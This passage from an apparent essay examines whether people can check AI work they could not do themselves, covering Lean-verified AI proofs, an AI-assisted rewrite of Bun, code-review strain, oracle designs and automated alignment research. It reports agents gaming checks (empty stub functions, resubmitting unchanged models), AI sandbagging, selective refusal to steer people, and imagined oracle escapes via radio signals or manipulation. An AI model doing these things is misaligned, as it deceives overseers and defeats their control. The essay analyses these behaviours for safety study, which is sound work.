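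It is also unclear how many of the 372 problems anyone had tried to solve. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of them itself, because those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. A correct answer to a question nobody had asked is new, but its newness is weak evidence that people couldn't have found it.

### A result about the prime numbers

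The strongest counterexample to the claim in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis is about the *zeros* of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which the function equals zero. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. All the zeros whose location is in doubt lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. According to the hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

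Before October, people could rule out zeros only in a narrowing region at the edge of the strip. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so this rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also means that the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by at most about x^(7/8).

The result has a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues report that somebody else has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, so there is little room for a mistake in it. Many mathematicians can read the statement, but nobody had proved it in more than 160 years of work by some of the best of them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human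 who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

The slogan is trivial if "could" means "could with unlimited time", so a defender can't rescue it by replying that people would have found this result eventually. Suppose, generously, that people had a 50% chance of finding it within fifty years, spread evenly over time. Their chance of finding it within two years, the longest window Yudkowsky usually has in mind, would be less than 3%. The model had a written and machine-checked proof in October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the result among the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, so it took more than the usual three hours of computing.

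### Navier–Stokes

A month before the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to prove that this can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The proof doesn't cover the case without such a force, which is what most people mean by the problem, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

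Lean accepted the formal proof, but this didn't settle whether the accompanying paper is correct. A formal proof can be valid even when the written proof it was meant to translate is wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, Astra wrote a valid one that used the correct factorisation. Anyone told only that the Lean version had passed would have wrongly concluded that the original proof was sound.

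They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires five and uses a different argument. The paper and the code also differ in a later bound on the fluid's pressure and in how they prove it. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

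People can now be confident that the theorem is true, but they can't be as confident in the argument they would read to learn why. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn from an AI's explanations as well as use its results.

Mathematicians had worked on these equations since the 1930s without settling the question. But Navier–Stokes is a weaker counterexample than the zeta result, because other people were getting close. By mid-August, a group including the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had found singularities in two related systems of equations. They verified their proofs in Lean and posted them the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says an investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into Codex, its coding tool. Because Buckmaster used Codex, the group's progress is also an imperfect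 measure of what people can do without AI.

### Yang–Mills

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture is about the space needed to turn a needle round. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that any method for settling formulas like the one with 100 switches must take exponential time in the worst cases. If the disproof is right, the time needed to solve such formulas grows more slowly than most theorists believed, but P and NP could still differ. OpenAI released the AI's output on both problems so that experts could begin to study it.

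The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed that its model had proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

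If the committee is right, this is evidence against the premise that people can verify something only if they understand why it works (line 1 of the argument behind the slogan). The physicists understood the question and trusted a program to check the answer.

But people also disagree about whether it was the right question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, points to the official description of the prize problem, which specifically excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI's proof is exactly this kind and that the claim to have solved part of the problem is therefore very misleading. This objection would stand even if all the proof's Lean code were correct. The committee later released the full manuscript, and Woit's follow-up, *The Shepherds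 Release the Flock*, describes its assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material as mostly a check that the code agrees with the written claims.

People could probably also have produced this proof themselves. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacle, and that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the AI may mainly have supplied skilled labour that nobody was willing or able to provide.

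### Checking without a formal language

Most useful work isn't written in Lean, and much of it can't be. Theoria, a system described in July 2026, tries to apply some of the same discipline to ordinary written solutions. It rewrites a solution as a series of steps and requires a justification for every change between steps, such as a calculation, a citation or a fact given in the problem. An unstated assumption then shows up as a change with no justification. AI judges examine the steps, and a person can challenge any step separately.

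Theoria's developers tested it on 185 expert-level exam questions. It approved 105 solutions, 96 of which were correct. AI judges that read each solution as a whole did about as well when they approved a similar number, but they erred on different questions, so using both methods could catch more errors than either alone.

The developers also gave the judges 95 proofs, each with a planted error. Judges working step by step caught 90 of the errors, and judges reading the whole proof caught 79. The gap was largest for hidden assumptions, of which the step-by-step judges caught 91% and the others 63%. The step-by-step judges also caught every fabricated citation. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misapplied theorems.

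These exam questions have known answers, so Theoria hasn't confirmed anything that people couldn't have produced. Its results show how much reliability people lose without a formal language. Nine of its 105 approvals were wrong, and it missed 5 of the 95 planted errors even though nobody had designed them to exploit these judges' weaknesses.

### Open-ended research

A clear counterexample is harder to find where nobody can say in advance exactly what would count as success. Suppose some researchers gave AI agents the question behind their own unpublished paper and then judged the agents' work. Having written the paper, they would be unusually well qualified to judge. But their approval wouldn't show that people can check research they couldn't have done, because they had already done it.

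In laboratory science, checking an AI's result may be easier than establishing whether people could have produced it themselves. Suppose an AI proposed a new drug after reading a laboratory's unpublished notes. Trials could show whether the drug worked, but not how much of the discovery the laboratory's staff had already made.

The zeta result and Erdős's first problem are enough to refute the slogan as a universal claim. In both cases, mathematicians had stated the question precisely, people had tried for decades to answer it, an AI succeeded, and ordinary software confirmed the answer. Brian and Larson's problem is a smaller example.

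None of this shows that people can do the same with a plan for acting on the world. A theorem has no side effects, so nobody has to show that it does no unacceptable harm before approving it. The nine lines of the zeta statement also use definitions that mathematicians agreed on long ago. To produce a comparable certificate for a plan to end the acute risk period, someone would have to define "nobody can build a dangerous AI" just as precisely, and then describe governments, laboratories and the people in them accurately enough for a proof about the description to hold in reality.

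## Can speed, scale and cheap labour be decisive without new insight?

The second reply to the claim starts from the fact that a plan for acting on the world, unlike a theorem, needs someone to carry it out. People may understand a plan completely and still lack the skilled hours to carry it out before the deadline. Such a plan is *labour-limited* when finding it (F) and checking it (C) both fit within the budget (B) but carrying it out (E) doesn't. An *insight-limited* plan is one that people can't find in time, even if they could easily carry it out once they had it.

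Labour can be decisive without much new insight. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination protects against smallpox, but the disease was still killing people in Africa, Asia and South America in 1967. That year, the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign to eradicate it. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. They had some better tools, including a new needle, but mostly they did on a huge scale what doctors had long known how to do.

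The boundary between the two kinds of plan isn't sharp, because enough labour can produce discoveries. A chemist who knows how to test a compound and has a million candidates needs patience more than insight. If Witten is right that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s, that proof also needed mostly labour.

Christiano expects speed and low cost to let AI transform the world before it has superhuman understanding, which is a version of this reply. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests that AI systems might even understand less than people but have other advantages, such as working through a sequence of steps much faster. He originally added that AI would also make human contributions to alignment obsolete before it had superhuman understanding, but he later retracted this claim.

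He also expects AI to be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks AI systems will be able to suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that involve many people at first and fewer as automation improves. That would make human checking easier, since people can judge a small piece of work more quickly than a whole project.

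### How checking limits the gain

Suppose a task needs 1,000 person-years of skilled work, so that 100 people would take ten years. If AI does the work and the same 100 people only check it, and checking takes 5% of the original effort, they need 50 person-years, or six months. This is a 20-fold gain, and a faster AI can't increase it, because the people already spend all their time checking. If checking takes 50% of the original effort, they need five years, and the gain can't exceed twofold.

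If checking takes a share k of the original effort, the gain is at most 1/k. The table shows this limit for a team of 100.

| Cost of checking | Time for a task of 1,000 person-years | Largest possible gain | Largest task they can finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 years | none | 200 person-years |
| 50% of the original effort | 5 years | 2-fold | 400 person-years |
| 5% | 6 months | 20-fold | 4,000 person-years |
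| 1% | about 5 weeks | 100-fold | 20,000 person-years |

These figures are optimistic. If reviewers reject half of what the AI submits and have to check each new attempt from scratch, they do twice as much checking, and a 20-fold gain becomes tenfold. Work that AI can't do reduces the gain even more. If people must do 10% of the task themselves, and checking the other 90% takes 5% of the labour of doing it, they need 145 person-years, and the gain is only about sevenfold. If a project also includes a year of waiting for experiments to finish, extra labour can't finish it in less than a year.

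A large gain in speed could still matter a lot, even on Yudkowsky's view. He writes in the preamble to MIRI's list that none of the difficulties he describes would be beyond human science if people had 100 years and unlimited retries. To fit a century of work into two years, people would need a 50-fold gain, so checking the work could take at most 2% of the effort of doing it. Even then, the speedup wouldn't give them unlimited retries.

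The value of cheap labour therefore depends heavily on k. People can lower k by running tests instead of reading the work, by checking only a sample, or by letting other AI systems do some of the checking. Software companies have tried all three.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he translated it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Programmers using Zig have to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working application, rejects many such mistakes.

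The plan was limited by labour. Engineers knew how to translate code from Zig to Rust, but there were 535,496 lines of it. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features. He says they would never have done it. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. That much use of Claude would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

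If Sumner's estimate is right, 11 days of one engineer's time replaced three person-years, a gain of about 100-fold. But no team of engineers did the same job for comparison, and the 11 days don't include the repairs and security reviews that followed. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

If Sumner had insisted on reading the whole finished change, the gain would have been less than threefold. It added just over a million lines. A person carefully reading 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to finish, which is more than a year of full-time work and roughly 40% of Sumner's estimate for the whole job.

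He relied mainly on tests instead. Bun already had a large set of them, written in a language that doesn't depend on Zig or Rust, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system there were 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the new code only after it had passed all the tests on every platform, and he made sure that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. Two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side.

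The first full translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of it worked at that point, and getting it to compile and pass the tests took most of the remaining time. At one stage the agents dealt with compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions.

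The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from a step that ran in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but not in the released version. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the new version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet, which supports Sumner's account.

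The port is good evidence that cheap labour can make a well-understood plan feasible. But it was easy to check partly because people had spent years writing the tests, and because the old program already defined what the new one should do. A team building something new would have to decide what to test for and then produce the tests.

### What happens when people can't keep up

Most organisations have less complete tests and rely more on people to review changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting.

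By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. After allowing for other changes at the company, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 46% to AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company coped largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became more superficial, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If the company had kept that share at 39%, the reviews with comments that its staff completed in April 2026 would have covered only about 1.7 times the original volume, rather than the 3.1 times it accepted.

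He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. In the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix for the same project than a new feature. AI reviewers may have been a good substitute for human ones, or much of the earlier human review may have achieved little. But these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems, so they can't rule out damage that takes longer to appear. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues think other companies would probably gain less.

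Public code also shows signs of thin review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI in the open-source projects it examines received no review or comment from anyone else.

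Studies disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that developers accepted agents' changes faster than human ones on average, possibly because the agents did narrower tasks. If so, people can keep k low by giving AI small, well-defined jobs, as Christiano expects early projects to do.

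### More code, but not much more software

Checking is only one of the human tasks that remain after AI has written the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, analysed data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, shrank at each stage of production:

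- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many *commits*, or saved sets of changes
- 1.5 times as many projects
- 1.3 times as many releases of finished software.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25. An elasticity below 1 means that a large amount of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. For example, let A be the AI's output and H the human effort that follows, with both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

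**output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).**

With H fixed at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Increasing A tenfold raises it by 26%, and an unlimited A gives the same 26%. The equal weights are invented, and a larger weight on the AI's part would allow a larger gain, but the gain is always finite when the elasticity is below 1. This limit is more general than 1/k because it covers all the human work at later stages, including deciding what to release.

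Releasing software doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't discovered them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that more activity doesn't prove that people are getting more usable software.

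These are averages over people working in ordinary ways, and better organisation could improve them. Interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames workflows that predate AI, and recommends smaller teams and more resources for the later stages. Sumner, who planned his whole project around testing, did far better than the average. People facing a catastrophe would have good reason to organise as carefully, but their work would be much harder to test than a translation.

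### When rivals have the same labour

Smallpox eradication faced many obstacles, but nobody was using the same methods to spread the disease. A group trying to stop dangerous AI would have rivals who could buy the same cheap labour. Yudkowsky describes a deadlock between actors of roughly equal ability, and making all of them 20 times more productive wouldn't obviously break it.

Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research, so he rejects the argument that self-improving AI would quickly create a lethal situation. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't make the problem go away, since if people don't solve alignment, there is no obvious reason to think that AI will. Even if AI can do alignment research, the outcome depends on how much it speeds up that work relative to the development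 of dangerous AI. Suppose that making AI safe would take ten years at the present pace, and that someone will build a catastrophically dangerous AI in five. If cheap labour speeds up both fivefold, safety takes two years and the dangerous AI arrives in one, which is still too soon. People succeed only if labour speeds up the safety work more than twice as much as it speeds up the dangerous work.

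Checking makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve. A careful group whose checking takes 5% of the original effort can gain at most 20-fold, while a rival that doesn't check its work has no such limit. The careful group would be under pressure to relax its standards. The company that He and colleagues studied relaxed its review when only a productivity target was at stake.

A group with a lead is in a better position. In Yudkowsky's best case, very few actors have AGI for the first three months to two years. A group with a 20-fold gain and a six-month lead could do ten years' worth of work before its rivals had the same labour. But this helps only if the group uses the lead for safety work and its AI is already good enough to do that work.

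Rivals may also want some of the same things done. If two companies use cheap labour to fix security holes in software they share, each benefits from the other's work. Equal access to that labour then helps both, at least until someone uses it to look for new holes to exploit.

The rivalry objection therefore defeats plans that depend on overpowering equally well-equipped opponents. It is weaker against plans that rely on a lead, a shared goal, or a task that AI speeds up more than it speeds up the danger, but anyone proposing such a plan has to show that the condition it relies on holds.

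### A workforce too large to be harmless

In item 5 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky says he usually gives one of two answers when people suggest using AI only for some task that sounds safe. Either the task needs powerful thinking, so the AI can't be kept safe by being weak, or doing the task would not stop a rival laboratory.

Cheap labour seems to avoid both, because each AI worker might be no more capable than an ordinary engineer. But a large group of individually harmless workers can be dangerous, just as an army can seize a capital city that no single soldier could. The workers' skills are also hard to restrict to good uses. In item 8, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Likewise, a workforce that can find and repair the security flaws in every important computer system can also exploit them.

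In item 9, Yudkowsky concludes that even a safe AGI, if one is possible, would have to operate with the ability to kill everybody or make itself more dangerous, and its builders would have to design it not to do either. He compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

If a workforce is powerful enough to stop every dangerous AI project, people can't count on its weakness to protect them, so cheap labour can't provide a weak pivotal act. Relying on cheap labour also undermines the original proposal, in which the AI only writes plans. People have no more labour than before if they carry out the plan alone, and if AI carries it out, their safety depends on how the AI behaves while it works.

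But the objection doesn't make the claim true. Suppose people devise, understand and approve a plan, but need a million AI workers to carry it out. Even if the workers are dangerous, people have verified a plan they couldn't have carried out unaided.

Nor does it show that a large workforce must be unsafe. People could split up the work so that no group of AI workers has access to much, prevent the groups from communicating, and keep the ability to switch them off. These precautions might fail, particularly if the workers are copies of one model that tend to make the same choices. But they don't depend on the AI being weak, and Yudkowsky's items 5 and 9 don't rule them out.

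### Approving the plan and checking the work

Someone who approves a plan hasn't checked the thousands or millions of actions that carry it out. Sumner's plan was sound, but soon after he set the agents to work on all the files, they began interfering with each other. One temporarily set aside unfinished changes, another brought changes back, and a third discarded changes. Later, their tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times. None of this was in the plan, and nothing suggests the agents meant harm.

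It did little damage because the work had no effect on Bun's users until Sumner accepted it. Many kinds of work allow a similar pause between doing something and relying on it. People can test a program before releasing it, check a proof before citing it and inspect a design before building it. For such work, checking what the AI has done is part of k, and this checking limits the gain from cheap labour but doesn't cancel it.

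Other work, such as negotiating with officials, operating machinery or defending a network against attackers, has immediate consequences, so people would have to check each of the AI's actions before it happened. If a plan took ten million actions and each check took a minute, checking would take about 83 person-years, or ten months for 100 people. That may be feasible, but the AI would lose much of its speed waiting for permission at every step. Reviewers could also miss harm that comes only from a combination of actions that each look innocent.

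Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every action. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is faulty. In a plan with ten million actions, that could still leave almost 10,000 faulty ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a single fault can do. Vaccinators can return to a house they missed, so a campaign can succeed despite thousands of mistakes. But if one action in ten million could release a dangerous AI, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it, and people would need safeguards that stopped the action even if no one was watching.

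## Is there a checkable plan strong enough to end the danger?

Cheap labour can only carry out a plan, so somebody still has to name a plan that would end the danger. The version of the claim that survived says that no plan is pivotal, checkable and safe to approve when nobody trusts its author. A counterexample would have to meet four conditions:

- It is *checkable*. In the time they have, people can establish that it works and does no unacceptable harm.
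- It is *beyond people unaided*. Without AI, they couldn't have found it or couldn't have carried it out in time.
- It is *decisive*. It would end the acute risk period or greatly shorten it.
- It is *safe without trust*. People's check works even if the planner is trying to deceive them.

A check that catches honest mistakes can still miss a flaw the planner hid on purpose, so a plan from an untrusted planner may be checkable but still unsafe to approve.

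"Decisive" is looser than Arbital's definition of a pivotal act, but it still excludes plans that merely help. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon complains that people use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay is enough if another plan can use it. A six-year delay is decisive if humanity has a plan that needs six years to make it permanently safe, but without such a plan the delay only postpones the danger.

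### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky's Arbital dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, describes a very safe machine. Alice wants to build an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safer than a *genie*, an AI that acts in the world. Bob points out that her oracle is safe only if its builders can reliably give it the sole goal of answering questions. It is also less useful than a genie unless she asks it how to build one, in which case it is no safer than a genie.

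Alice adds restrictions, and Bob finds a way around each. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, and he suggests that the AI might influence the radio signal through the currents in its own circuits. She runs it inside three layers of simulation, and he says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She limits its output to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and asks it which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob answers that a hostile AI could use even that choice to steer people towards building another hostile AI.

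Finally, Alice settles for the proof-only AI from Arbital's article on pivotal acts, whose operators learn only whether a theorem they chose is provable. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says the machine is now useless. Alice thinks it could advance mathematics by more than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's researchers hardly ever have an exact theorem they want to prove, and when they do, they settle it within about a week. The machine would put some fields decades ahead, but theirs perhaps a month ahead, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If the machine suggested theorems too, it could hide a dangerous flaw in the design of future AI.

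Alice was right about the mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations, and Lean confirmed the proofs. The oracle can therefore do what people can't do unaided, and they can check its proofs and use it safely without trusting it. But nobody has shown how proving theorems would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

A proposal from August 2022 aims to make such a machine decisive by letting people extract complete designs from an untrusted AI without letting it choose which design they get. The 100-switch problem shows how this could work. Once people know that some setting obeys all the rules, they ask whether any such setting has switch 1 off. If the AI proves that one does, they fix the switch off, and if it proves that none does, they fix it on. They repeat this for each remaining switch in turn. After 100 questions they have a complete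 setting, which is always the one that comes first in a fixed order. A comment on the Arbital dialogue suggests much the same questions.

Proving that no setting works may take more than a short certificate, so the proposal uses interactive proofs. The method is a good answer to the worry that a hostile planner will select a convincing but harmful plan, because only one answer is acceptable. The proposal's author is less confident about what people could do with the answers:

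- They could have software and hardware designed to a specification, find security flaws and break codes. This seems clearly possible but probably not decisive, and news of it might draw more investment into AI.
- They could ask for nanotechnology. That would be decisive, but someone would first have to specify the device and its manufacture mathematically.
- They could search for AI designs that people can understand. This might be decisive, but someone would have to define a suitable class of understandable designs.

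One commenter objected that knowing a nanotechnology problem has a solution doesn't reveal the solution. The author replied that repeated questions can extract it, but concedes that people have no mathematical definition of the questions they most want answered.

The AI also keeps the choice of whether to answer, so it could refuse some questions to steer people towards a plan it prefers. The author considers this a potentially fatal obstacle. Over 100 questions, its refusals could form 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns. If people commit to stopping for good at the first refusal, only 101 outcomes remain, because the AI can refuse at any one of the questions or at none. That leaves much less room for steering, but people would also get nothing whenever a question was too hard.

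Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide their abilities. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replies that an AI trained in a field with plenty of data could still fail on purpose in a field with little.

Even a machine-checked design for a nanotechnology device would be only part of a plan. People would still have to judge whether its specification rules out harm, and what would happen if they used the device to stop other AI developers.

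### Alignment research by AI

Alignment research is more likely to be decisive. If people could verify a method for aligning AI much more capable than themselves, they could build an AI they trusted and give it tasks too dangerous for an untrusted one. But anyone who ignored the method could still build a dangerous AI, so the method would end the danger only if every developer adopted it or someone used aligned AI to stop those who didn't.

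*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how far people can already check such work. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

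The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering one test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give.

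The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods mostly helped in Petri too, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

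This comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study also doesn't show that people couldn't have found these methods. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents mainly supplied labour, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

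The researchers removed much of the need to trust the agents by having a separate program score each trained model on test questions the agents couldn't see. Even so, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitor was itself Opus 4.8, so people relied on one copy of the model to catch others. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. The company warns that future models might not.

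Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is a weak test of whether an AI can align a stronger successor, because the two models score 156 and 158 on a general capability index, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% comes from the same audit Sonnet 5 was optimizing for.

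### What nobody can measure yet

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. A far more capable AI might fail in ways that nobody has thought to test, or only after days of independent work. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, which assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it could write them only because it had survived the failure.

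In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that people could approve disastrous alignment research even if no AI were trying to deceive them. Developers can't release a dangerous AI to see whether it turns on them, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it carries over. Scientists often make such judgments badly. Later experiments usually correct them, as they corrected the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible aether, but with a dangerous AI the correction may come too late.

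Evidence from many AI-written papers may also be much weaker than it looks. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of wrongly finding that a dangerous AI is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more hidden assumptions than human ones, because the agents share training data and often weights.

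They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't looking for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is taking a test. A reviewer could fix this in seconds, but might never look at the file name.

Christiano is more hopeful, and counts contributions to alignment research among the proposals he thinks people could verify. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to become superhuman at manipulating reviewers before it becomes superhuman at research, because developers will train it mainly for research and give it tools and collaborators to help with that work. If he is right, people may get a good deal of useful alignment work from AI while they can still judge it.

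Other kinds of AI research may speed up even more in that time. Kosoy suspects that goals are much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

AI-written alignment research could therefore meet all four conditions only if people had good reason to believe that methods that work on models they can test also work on models they can't. The August study doesn't provide that reason. Its largest test of a method from the main experiments used a model only a few times bigger than the original.

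### Many contributions instead of one act

Christiano doesn't think any single plan has to be decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. He argues that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's access to computers could also dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He accepts that achieving such restrictions through ordinary political influence would be historically unusual, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

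Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he recommends *pivotal processes*, in which many institutions each bring about part of a decisive change. A laboratory that intended to burn everyone else's GPUs would frighten its rivals, who might rush to act first. It would also need staff willing to violate other people's property and national borders.

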